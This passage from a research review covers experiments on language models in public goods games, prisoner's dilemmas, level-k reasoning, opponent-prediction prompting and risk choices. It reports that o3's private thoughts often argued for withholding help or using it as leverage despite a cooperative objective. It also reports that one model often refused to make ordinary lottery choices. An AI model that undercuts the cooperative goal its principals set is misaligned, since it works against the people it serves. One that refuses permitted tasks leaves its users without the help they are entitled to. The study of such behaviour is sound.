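Li and Shirado next put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four in every possible mix. Each group played ten rounds of the public goods game and saw the previous round's choices and earnings. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20 percent of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started out cooperating 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 somewhat more, and the group's rate ended below 50 percent.

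In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it shared in GPT-4o's contributions while keeping more of its own points. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. These totals don't match the published sample prompt. Its 100 points per round would put every group's average between 1,000 and 2,000, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gap.

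In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every player joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that does not, and then decides how much of 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Players also receive 20 more tokens per round, which members of the sanctioning group can use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 away. If nobody uses sanctions, each player ends the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributes fully and 40 when nobody contributes.

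The experiments ran between January and March 2025. In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riding (% of decisions) | Pattern over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | Increasingly cooperative |
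| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | No change |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | Increasingly defecting |

All four ordinary models contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. Llama's average was close to the 18.3 tokens that people contributed in the experiment this one is modelled on. The prompt required every model to write its reasons before deciding, so chain-of-thought prompting can't explain the gap. It must come from some difference between the models, possibly their training in reasoning.

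The reasoning models also failed in different ways. Copies of o1-mini gradually stopped contributing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever the others did. Contributions by o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung up and down, but each was run only once because of cost, so there is very little data to support this pattern.

o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, which suggests that more reasoning does not always reduce cooperation, although the last figure comes from a single run. High-effort o3-mini still earned only about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or used sanctions. Its copies punished each other almost as often as they rewarded each other, and each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total.

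Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then varied the multiplier, the sanctions and the number of tokens for Llama and o1-mini, with one run per variation. In every variation, Llama contributed at least 85 percent of its tokens and o1-mini at most half, so the difference between them does not depend on the exact payoffs.

### How reasoning can lead to defection

The usual explanation is that the reasoning text works out the player's own payoff for each action, finds the dominant one, and ends by choosing it. Li and Shirado's public goods game shows how this works. A contribution of 100 points becomes 200, which the four players share, so the contributor gets back 50. The player's payoff also depends on how many of the other three contribute:

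| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, a player who keeps the points ends up with 50 more. A model that fills in this table and picks the larger number will therefore defect, even though each player gets 200 if all contribute and only 100 if none do. A model that answers without reasoning step by step may not make this comparison.

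GPT-4o sometimes reasoned this way. In one five-step trial, it clarified the objective, analysed the consequences of cooperating and then of defecting, compared the two, and finally considered uncertainty and made sure its choice served its self-interest. The prompt had not mentioned self-interest; the model added that goal while reasoning.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues looked for such arguments by having GPT-4o label the reasons that models gave. When o1-mini decided how much to contribute, 28.3 percent of its explanations contained a free-riding argument and 35.9 percent appealed to Nash equilibrium or similar principles. For the increasingly cooperative models, the figures were 0.1 and 3.6 percent. The cooperative models also considered payoffs, with economic reasoning in 86.4 percent of their explanations, compared with 92.0 percent of o1-mini's. But they more often expected their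 contributions to affect what others did. Llama, for example, argued that a large contribution would raise the project's earnings and its own, and might influence how others used their rewards and punishments.

A model can also identify the selfish action and not take it. In a sample response from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), the model notes that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing, but argues for a small contribution to signal willingness to cooperate. The game lasts five rounds, so the signal could also benefit the player later.

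A model's written reasoning may not reliably show what caused its choice. Perrault and Wilder found that one model differed noticeably from others in deciding whether to give preferred tasks to a particular counterparty, but its chain of thought did not clearly give the relevant fact about that counterparty as a reason. For closed models, researchers often see only a summary of the reasoning. Li and Shirado's chain-of-thought experiment is stronger evidence because they changed the amount of reasoning and saw the choices change.

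### The same calculation in a repeated game

Comparing payoffs can also lead to cooperation if the game repeats, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the four players will play another round with probability δ each time, and the other three follow grim trigger, contributing only until someone keeps their points. A player who always contributes expects

200 + 200δ + 200δ² + … = 200 / (1 − δ)

A player who keeps the points now gets 250 once and 100 in every later round:

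250 + 100δ / (1 − δ)

Contributing is at least as good as defecting when 200 ≥ 250 − 150δ, where δ is the chance of another round. This holds when δ is at least 1/3. If the chance is 80 percent, contributing is worth 1,000 points and defecting is worth 650.

A model can reach this result only if it considers later rounds and expects the others to respond to its choice. Li and Shirado deliberately did not tell their models in advance that the game would repeat, so o1's low cooperation in their ten-round game doesn't show how o1 would act if it knew the chance of another round.

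In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did tell models that another round would follow with high probability, such as 99 percent. They tested seven open models in four games of up to 500 rounds, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the models to aim for long-term rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven cooperated in practically every round once the prompt showed at least one previous round. In the public goods game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 2.9 percent of rounds when the prompt showed no previous rounds and in all rounds when it showed one. This fits the calculation above, since players who cannot see past moves cannot reward or punish them.

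Showing models a longer history of play reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model, fell from 92.1 percent with two visible rounds to 20.6 percent with 80.

Written reasoning generally made this decline worse. With 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly but in only 6.9 percent when it reasoned first. This is an extreme case, because Liu and colleagues chose the game with the largest gap for each model. They suggest that the reasoning text lists past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. In one of the four games, they replaced most of the visible history with invented records of cooperation while keeping the number of rounds the same. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the content of the history mattered and not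 just its length.

They also fine-tuned one of the weaker models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. The examples came only from the public goods game, but cooperation rose in all four games. With 80 visible rounds, it rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in the public goods game and from 85.3 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. Because 98 percent of the examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. The actions have different names in the other games, so the model did not simply memorise the name of the cooperative action.

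### Whether models are just following instructions

A model that defects may be following its instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, so defection in their one-shot games shows that a model can find the dominant action but gives little evidence of what it would do without that goal.

This objection applies less directly to the two 2025 studies, whose prompts did not state a goal but still contained hints of one. Li and Shirado described the situation as a game in which players earn points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed players their total payoff, gave their rank in the sample history, and asked them to reason deeply about "the best strategy" when choosing a group. A model could infer from these hints that it was supposed to maximise its score. A reasoning model might then defect more often because it is better at recognising a textbook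 exercise, not because it gives less weight to the other players' interests.

No published study appears to test models both with and without a stated goal of maximising their points in a single design. The closest comparison is between two studies of GPT-4o in public goods games where each unit contributed returns half a unit to the contributor. Li and Shirado stated no goal, and GPT-4o cooperated in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 percent with 15 reasoning steps. When Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points and asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, it cooperated about 20 percent of the time. This suggests that reasoning lowered cooperation more than the stated goal did, but the comparison is rough because the number of players, the wording and the amount of reasoning also differed.

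A proper test would give one model four versions of the same game, with and without the goal in the prompt and with and without reasoning. If reasoning reduced cooperation only when the prompt included the goal, the model would more likely be following instructions. If reasoning reduced cooperation even without the goal in the prompt, the model would have to be inferring the goal or supplying it itself.

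Some behaviour is hard to explain as following instructions. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests agents that have a cooperative objective and lose nothing by helping each other. Even so, 39.3 percent of the private thoughts of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 contained arguments for withholding help or using it as leverage. None of the thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did, although those models can also reason at length. Models don't always follow explicit instructions about cooperation either. When no payoff in the prompt was above 1, all five models that Han and colleagues tested cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one.

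Telling a model to maximise points also doesn't always make it defect. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models this goal in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, along with a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar the other player's reasoning was to their own. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent.

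Many of them treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. In this game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability b if the model cooperates, and always defects if the model defects. Cooperating is then worth 2b on average and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 0.5.

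Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory allows a player to treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar player will do. Causal decision theory rules this out because the choice has no effect on the other player, so it recommends defection at any score. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and some of its explanations followed the causal argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent. It cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent but never at the highest scores. All the models gave important weight to their own payoff, so much of the difference in their behavior came from what they believed about the other player.

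### Newer models

Reasoning models did not generally cooperate less in later experiments. De Melo and colleagues ran their 20-round prisoner's dilemma with three newer models that have built-in reasoning and three older models that lack it. The older models' cooperation rates ranged from 42.9 percent for GPT-4o to 56.8 percent for Claude 3.5, and the newer models' rates were all between 52 and 57 percent.

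The newer models also cooperated more reliably when cooperation served their own interests. In the harmony game, where cooperating always pays more, they cooperated every time, compared with about 60 percent for the older models. Some of the older models' explanations focused on matching the partner and did not account for cooperation being the better choice whatever the partner did. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the model generations also differ in other ways. De Melo and colleagues also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but made no such request in most of the older models' prisoner's dilemma runs.

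Testing the same model with and without extended thinking avoids having to compare different model generations. In Affonso's games, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 percent of rounds in its standard version and 26.5 percent in its thinking version. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point. The standard versions also wrote visible reasoning with their choices, so these figures measure only the effect of the extra thinking.

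Tewolde and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning and with no reasoning or explanation. In one-shot games, it defected almost every time in both modes. In repeated games, on a scale where 0 percent is the payoff from universal defection and 100 percent is the payoff from universal cooperation, it averaged 63 percent with reasoning and 65 percent without. These averages also depend on the other players' choices, but they show no sign that reasoning made the model a worse partner.

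In one-shot games, then, the difference seen in 2025 between reasoning and ordinary models has largely disappeared, because newer models defect even without reasoning, at least when told to maximise their points. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers now train ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models, so an ordinary model could learn the conclusions without writing out the steps. They did not test this, but a result from de Melo and colleagues fits it. Newer models still did better than older ones in the harmony game when allowed less thinking, so at least part of the improvement probably came from training.

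## Prompts that make a model predict its opponent

Step-by-step reasoning lowered cooperation in some older models, apparently because they compared their own payoffs and picked the dominant action. Many games have no dominant action, so the best move depends on what the other player will do. Researchers have therefore tried game-theoretic prompting, in which they state an equilibrium in the prompt, give a procedure for finding a best response, or ask the model to predict what its opponent will do before choosing.

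### Level-k reasoning

The beauty contest, in which the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins, shows how the predictions of level-k players build on each other. A level-0 player picks a number from 0 to 100 at random, so a group of them averages 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses two-thirds of it, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33 and guesses 22. In general, a level-k player guesses

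50 × (2/3)ᵏ

The guesses continue through 15 and 10 towards 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. If everyone guesses 0, nobody gains by guessing anything else.

Deeper reasoning does not always win. If a large group's guesses average 37, which is typical of people's first guesses, the winning number is about 25. A player who guesses 0, the equilibrium, will probably lose to someone who reasons between level 1 and level 2. Moving a model towards equilibrium therefore raises its payoff only if its opponents are also close to equilibrium or would otherwise exploit it.

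### How deeply models reason by default

In 2025, Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, estimated the reasoning depth of 22 models, six of them small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 13 games 30 times. The researchers assumed that a model's choices come from a mix of levels with an average of τ, and that a level-k player expects its opponents to be a mix of all the lower levels. A level-k player then picks action a with probability

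exp(γ k U(a)) / Σ exp(γ k U(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. U is the action's expected payoff given the player's beliefs, and γ measures how reliably the player picks the better-paying action. At level 0 every exponent is zero, so the player chooses at random. Jia and colleagues looked for the values of τ and γ that best fit each model's choices.

The estimates for four models in three of the games are:

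| Model | Competitive game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

The models' written reasoning shows different approaches, which may explain why none reasoned deeply in every game. OpenAI's o1 usually looked for the action with the best worst case, sometimes assuming that the opponent would try to hurt it. OpenAI's o3-mini usually predicted the opponent's move and responded to it, while DeepSeek-R1 assumed that opponents would pursue their own payoffs. Longer reasoning did not mean greater depth: R1 averaged about 11,000 tokens in the competitive game and 1,800 in the stag hunt.

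However, these numbers are less informative about reasoning depth than they look. In the prisoner's dilemma, every player at level 1 or above prefers to defect, so the choices cannot distinguish shallow reasoning from deep reasoning. In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 8 each and two players who choose the safe action get 5 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 7. Against a random opponent, cooperating earns 4 on average and the safe action earns 6, so a level-1 player plays safe, and so does every deeper one. A model that reliably cooperates therefore can't score high on this scale, even though mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players.

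The τ estimates for GLM-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5 are uninformative in 12 of the 13 games because the published γ is zero. Every action then has the same probability at every level, so any value of τ fits equally well.

Chain-of-thought prompting had no consistent effect on estimated depth. In the competitive game, it raised the estimate for Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 and lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51. Claude misread some payoffs but corrected itself partway through. GPT-4o's reasoning started from the false premise that its opponent was trying to minimise GPT-4o's payoff, and later steps built on that premise instead of correcting it.

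Jia and colleagues also asked the models to consider how a person with given traits, such as age, sex and religion, would decide. A female persona raised estimated depth in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and one of IBM's Granite models. Most of the other persona effects may be noise, since about 30 of the 484 published coefficients are significant at the 5 percent level and chance alone would produce about 24.

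A model can also play better by predicting its opponent more accurately, without reasoning at a deeper level. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, to find programs that reproduce how people and models play against adaptive bots. By this measure, people and all the models tested are level-1 players, meaning they predict the opponent's next move from its past moves but do not consider that the opponent may be predicting theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 still won more often than people. The programs that fit people and GPT-OSS-120B track only how often the opponent has made each move, while those that fit the stronger models track more complex patterns.

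### Asking for a prediction before a choice

The best-known prompt that makes a model predict its opponent comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models*, which Akata, Schulz and colleagues released as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The published version tests GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B in 1,224 two-player, two-action games of ten rounds each. The models ran at temperature zero and answered with a single token.

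GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by being unforgiving. In this version, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 points, mutual defection gives each 5, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. GPT-4 always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated. But when a partner defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. This earned it 90 points, compared with 72 if it had forgiven the partner immediately. When the researchers told it in advance how this partner would play, it defected from the start, which raises the total to 95.

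GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. In the 2023 preprint, it then returned to cooperation in round 3. This helps the partner but lowers GPT-4's own score, so by that measure its refusal to forgive was not a mistake. Defecting in round 2 and cooperating from round 3 gives GPT-4 10 + 8 × 8 = 74 points.

GPT-4 made a mistake in the repeated Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. If they match, the player who prefers that activity gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they don't match, both get nothing. People who play repeatedly often take turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the activities, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred activity every time, so it matched the program in half the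 rounds and earned 50 points, while taking turns would have earned 85. It still did not alternate when the labels, the cover story or the payoffs were changed.

GPT-4 had detected the program's pattern. When asked to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it watched the game as an outsider. The researchers therefore asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 then alternated correctly from round 5 and matched the program in eight of ten rounds, for a total of 71 points.

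In another test of the prompt, 195 people each played ten rounds of both games against GPT-4. Some faced the ordinary version and others the version that predicted their move before choosing its own. Participants were told that the other player could be a person or an artificial agent. In the Battle of the Sexes, the prediction prompt led the players to match choices more often and raised participants' average score by about 0.74 points per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not detectably change participants' scores. The prompt also made participants more likely to think they were playing a person.

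The ordinary version answered in one token, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of predicting the opponent from the benefit of having more room to reason. A control prompt asking for reasoning of similar length about something other than the opponent's next move would help separate them.

GPT-4 made correct predictions but did not use them, and a model may also play well without understanding its opponent, so prediction and play need separate tests. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) scores a model's forecasts separately from its moves, using simulated opponents whose true probability of each action is known. It compares the forecasts with two simple baselines, one that always predicts 50 percent and one that predicts from the frequency of past actions. A model whose forecasts don't beat these baselines has shown little insight into its opponent, even if it wins the game.

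Other researchers build this separation into the agent. In *SOM* (2026), the model first infers which factors seem to drive the opponent's decisions, then uses them to predict the opponent's next action. It revises these factors after each move.

### Letting a program test the responses

A model asked for only one prediction must still find a good response by itself. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) added a program that repeatedly asks the model for responses and tests them. They used Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, and told it to care only about its own gains.

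One of the games tested is Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, and the player who wins more battlefields wins the game. With 8 troops, each player has 45 possible allocations. When Llama chose without help, 12 of the 13 allocations it favoured were easy to beat. Its two favourites each left two battlefields empty, so they could never win.

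Llama chose somewhat better allocations when asked to predict its opponent first, but the allocations were not reliably strong. Adding another level, in which Llama responded to its own earlier suggestion, did not significantly improve them further.

Kempinski and colleagues' simplest algorithm is iterated best response, which resembles climbing the levels of level-k reasoning. It starts with a mixed strategy, and the program then builds each new level as follows:

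1. It draws an action from the previous level's mixed strategy, tells the model that the opponent will probably play it, and asks for a response. It repeats this to collect a set of candidates.
2. It draws a fresh sample of actions from the previous level and calculates each candidate's average payoff against them. The candidate with the highest average wins the round.
3. It repeats the contest many times. The new mixed strategy plays each candidate with a probability equal to its share of wins.

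The language model only suggests responses. The program calculates the payoffs, discards weak suggestions and sets the probabilities.

In Colonel Blotto, this procedure produced strategies that repeated about every three levels. Each level beat the one before it but could lose to the one two levels back, as in rock-paper-scissors. These strategies sometimes earned more than those of any other method, but an opponent who knew the current strategy could easily beat it.

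Fictitious play reduces this problem by drawing the opponent's actions from all previous levels with equal weight, both when the program prompts the model for responses and when it scores them. A new strategy therefore has to do well against all of those levels, so the probabilities change more gradually.

The policy-space method starts with a list of two randomly chosen actions. It calculates the Nash equilibrium of the game limited to the listed actions, then prompts the model to respond to actions drawn from that equilibrium. It adds the most common response to the list and calculates the equilibrium again.

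Kempinski and colleagues measured each strategy's exploitability, the most an opponent can gain by best-responding to it, so lower is better. Besides Blotto, their games include the tennis coach game, where two coaches choose the order in which their players compete, and an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays but only the highest wins the prize. In the 11–20 game, each player receives the amount they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one less than the other player.

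| Game | Iterated best response | Fictitious play | Policy-space method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11–20 game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

In Blotto, all three algorithms earned at least as much as unaided Llama, whether Llama answered directly or used chain-of-thought reasoning. In the auction, the policy-space method tied with Llama's direct answers and did not beat its chain-of-thought answers, and the other two algorithms did not converge on a stable strategy.

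Low exploitability can also be misleading. Unaided Llama was fairly hard to exploit in Blotto because it chose almost at random, which left no single pattern to attack, but it wasted many turns on allocations that rarely win. In the prisoner's dilemma, zero exploitability means always defecting, so two players using these algorithms would get lower payoffs than two cooperators.

Kempinski and colleagues prove that a simplified policy-space method always reaches a Nash equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting every possible action. The list of suggested actions then eventually includes all of them, and the program solves the full game. The proof would also hold if the suggestions came from a random number generator. A good model can shorten the search, and running the same loop with random suggestions would show by how much.

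These results come from an old model, and newer models may need less help with Blotto. But Foster's matching-pennies experiments showed in November 2026 that some newer models can be exploited.

### Predicting a strategy instead of a move

Social chain-of-thought predicts only the opponent's next move, which is not enough to sustain cooperation in a repeated game. Kang (2026) shows why in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* and proposes predicting the opponent's whole strategy.

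In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator loses 5. Defection is dominant, so a player who predicts the opponent's next move and chooses the best response to it always defects, whether or not the prediction is correct.

Now suppose the player predicts that the opponent will cooperate until someone exploits it, defect for three rounds, and then cooperate again. Each later round counts 0.75 times as much as the one before. Cooperating throughout is worth

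3 / (1 − 0.75) = 12

Defecting throughout earns 5 in every fourth round and 0 in the rounds between:

5 / (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 7.3

Cooperation is now the better choice, even for a player who cares only about its own points.

Kang's procedure, posterior-sampling best response, starts with a set of strategies that the opponent might be using. The player draws one according to the posterior, which is the probability of each strategy given the moves so far, and plays the best response to it. In the experiments, the language model names the opponent's likely strategy, and a program simulates several possible replies and picks the one with the highest payoff.

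Responding to one sampled strategy can be worse than responding to the full range of possibilities. Kang proves that, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ:

1 − Σ p²

where p is the probability of each strategy. If one strategy has a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, the limit is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. At 99 and 1 percent, it falls to about 0.02. The loss therefore shrinks as the player becomes more certain.

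The main theorem states that players who all use this procedure will eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. It applies to games that continue indefinitely and in which everyone sees every move. It also depends on three assumptions:

- At least one player could do as well by committing to a single action, with the others best-responding, as it can guarantee itself in ordinary play. This is close to a Stackelberg leader's problem of predicting the follower, and it rules out games such as rock-paper-scissors.
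- Each player's initial beliefs give some probability to whatever can actually happen.
- The menu is finite and contains the opponent's real strategy. As the game goes on, the probabilities concentrate on that strategy or on others that would lead to the same payoffs.

The menu assumption is hard to satisfy when the opponent is also learning, because the opponent's strategy is then the whole rule by which it updates its beliefs and responds. Kang treats this rule as one fixed strategy, but it still has to be on the menu. The theorem also doesn't specify how long convergence takes or which equilibrium the players will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection would satisfy the theorem.

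Kang proves a weaker result for social chain-of-thought. If every player's predictions become accurate and each player chooses the best response to them, play settles into an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. GPT-4 cooperated slightly more with people when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict before choosing. This is consistent with Kang's result because they did not force GPT-4 to play the best response.

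Kang tested the procedures with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from 2026. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes, and games about two firms choosing when to run promotions, a helper whose recipient may stop working, and a seller who can secretly supply poor quality. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, with a 75 percent chance of another round after that. Kang ran each combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

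Almost any method could reach some equilibrium. Social chain-of-thought and posterior sampling reached one in every scored round of all five games. Direct answers did the same in four games but never reached one in the quality game.

Kang then described a cooperative equilibrium in the prompt and told the models to expect the opponent to follow it. Models using posterior sampling followed the equilibrium path in 99.5 to 100 percent of scored rounds, while those using direct answers or social chain-of-thought followed it in 0 percent in every game. When the models had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards, they followed the path in 73 to 79 percent of rounds with posterior sampling and in at most 15 percent with the other methods.

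This is good evidence that the procedure can carry out a cooperative plan, but not that models would find the plan themselves, because the prompt described it and made it seem likely. The procedure also relied heavily on the simulation program, so a fairer comparison would give the other methods the same simulated payoffs. The direct-answer version had Qwen's built-in reasoning switched off, so it does not show how well the model would do with its usual reasoning. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players could coordinate perfectly on a pattern other than the one in the prompt and still score zero.

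### Which procedures improve payoffs and coordination

There is fairly strong evidence that predicting the other player's next move improves coordination, since GPT-4 coordinated better with both a program and human partners when prompted to do so. In the Battle of the Sexes, better coordination also meant higher payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same prompt brought human partners no measurable gain, and always playing the best response to the prediction only moves play towards mutual defection.

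The algorithms in *Game of Thoughts* are better suited to competition. Fictitious play has the strongest support among them. In Blotto and the tennis coach game, it earned more than unaided Llama and was harder to exploit than iterated best response. In the auction, the policy-space method was the hardest to exploit but earned no more than Llama's direct answers, so its only benefit there was to move play closer to equilibrium.

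Posterior sampling can improve payoffs and coordination in repeated games. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma and quality game, the cooperative path gives each player a payoff of 3 per round, compared with 0 in the one-round equilibrium. But so far, posterior sampling has achieved this only when the prompt supplied the cooperative strategy.

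## How models act when outcomes or partners are uncertain

A player who predicts an opponent's strategy well can still face uncertainty. Chance may affect the payoffs, so the player knows the odds of each outcome but not which one will occur. The player may know little about its partner, such as how generous it is or how it reasons. The player also may not know which round will be the last.

A self-interested player should respond differently in each case. If a large loss is possible, it can be worth giving up some of its payoff for safety. Information about a partner changes what the player can expect from cooperating. If the player doesn't know when the game will end, it can be worth continuing to cooperate.

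### How much risk models accept

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 10 tokens. A risk-neutral player considers only this average, so it takes any sure amount above 10 and gambles if offered less. A risk-averse player gives up some of the average payoff for certainty, and might prefer a sure 8 tokens to the gamble. A player's certainty equivalent is the sure amount it values exactly as much as the gamble.

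The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 whole tokens, and each model faced every choice 50 times. A model that gambles when offered 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 scores about 9.5, which counts as risk neutral on this scale. The scores of OpenAI's full-size models moved closer to 9.5 over time: GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

The likely reason is that newer models calculate each option's average payoff and pick the larger one. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt asked for reasoning or showed all the choices together, both of which make the calculation easier. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar divide among 20 models choosing between pairs of lotteries. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who always picks the higher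 average payoff. For ordinary models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. Their choices also depended on the order of the options and on whether the prompt described gains or losses.

In repeated games, players often have to infer the odds from past results, so Ge and colleagues also presented the lotteries as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The reasoning models' choices changed moderately, while the ordinary models moved much further from the average-payoff rule. The experiment used only three basic pairs of lotteries, so the size of this difference may not be the same for other lotteries.

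In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. Each model chose between two investment portfolios with a single token, so it could not write out a calculation first. The researchers assume that a model values a portfolio at

μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return in percent, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) and a higher β means more risk aversion. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has an average return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. With Qwen's β, the portfolios are worth 4.6 and 6.9, so it should choose the riskier one. With Ministral's β, they are worth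 3.6 and −1.4, so it should choose the safer one.

This finding is compatible with the trend towards risk neutrality, because most of the twelve models were older, none could reason before answering, and a question about someone's annual portfolio may itself prompt cautious answers.

Even the newest models can become risk averse when the stakes are high. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk neutral to giving up about 8 percent of the average payoff for certainty. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 24 percent at the highest stakes, so it valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about $7.6 million.

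Some models also took less risk when choosing for a person than for themselves. In the token lottery, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a human. Claude Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Claude Opus 5, was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

How researchers present a choice can also change a model's answer. Showing Opus 5 all the choices together instead of separately moved its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found broader effects in four older models. Asking them to choose from a list instead of answering freely significantly changed their behaviour in about half of a set of games that included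 one about risk.

### The collective-risk dilemma

In the collective-risk dilemma, a group faces a shared risk that it can pay to remove. Researchers devised the game to study cooperation on climate change. Huynh, Pham and colleagues gave it to language models in October 2026 (*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, 2026). Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

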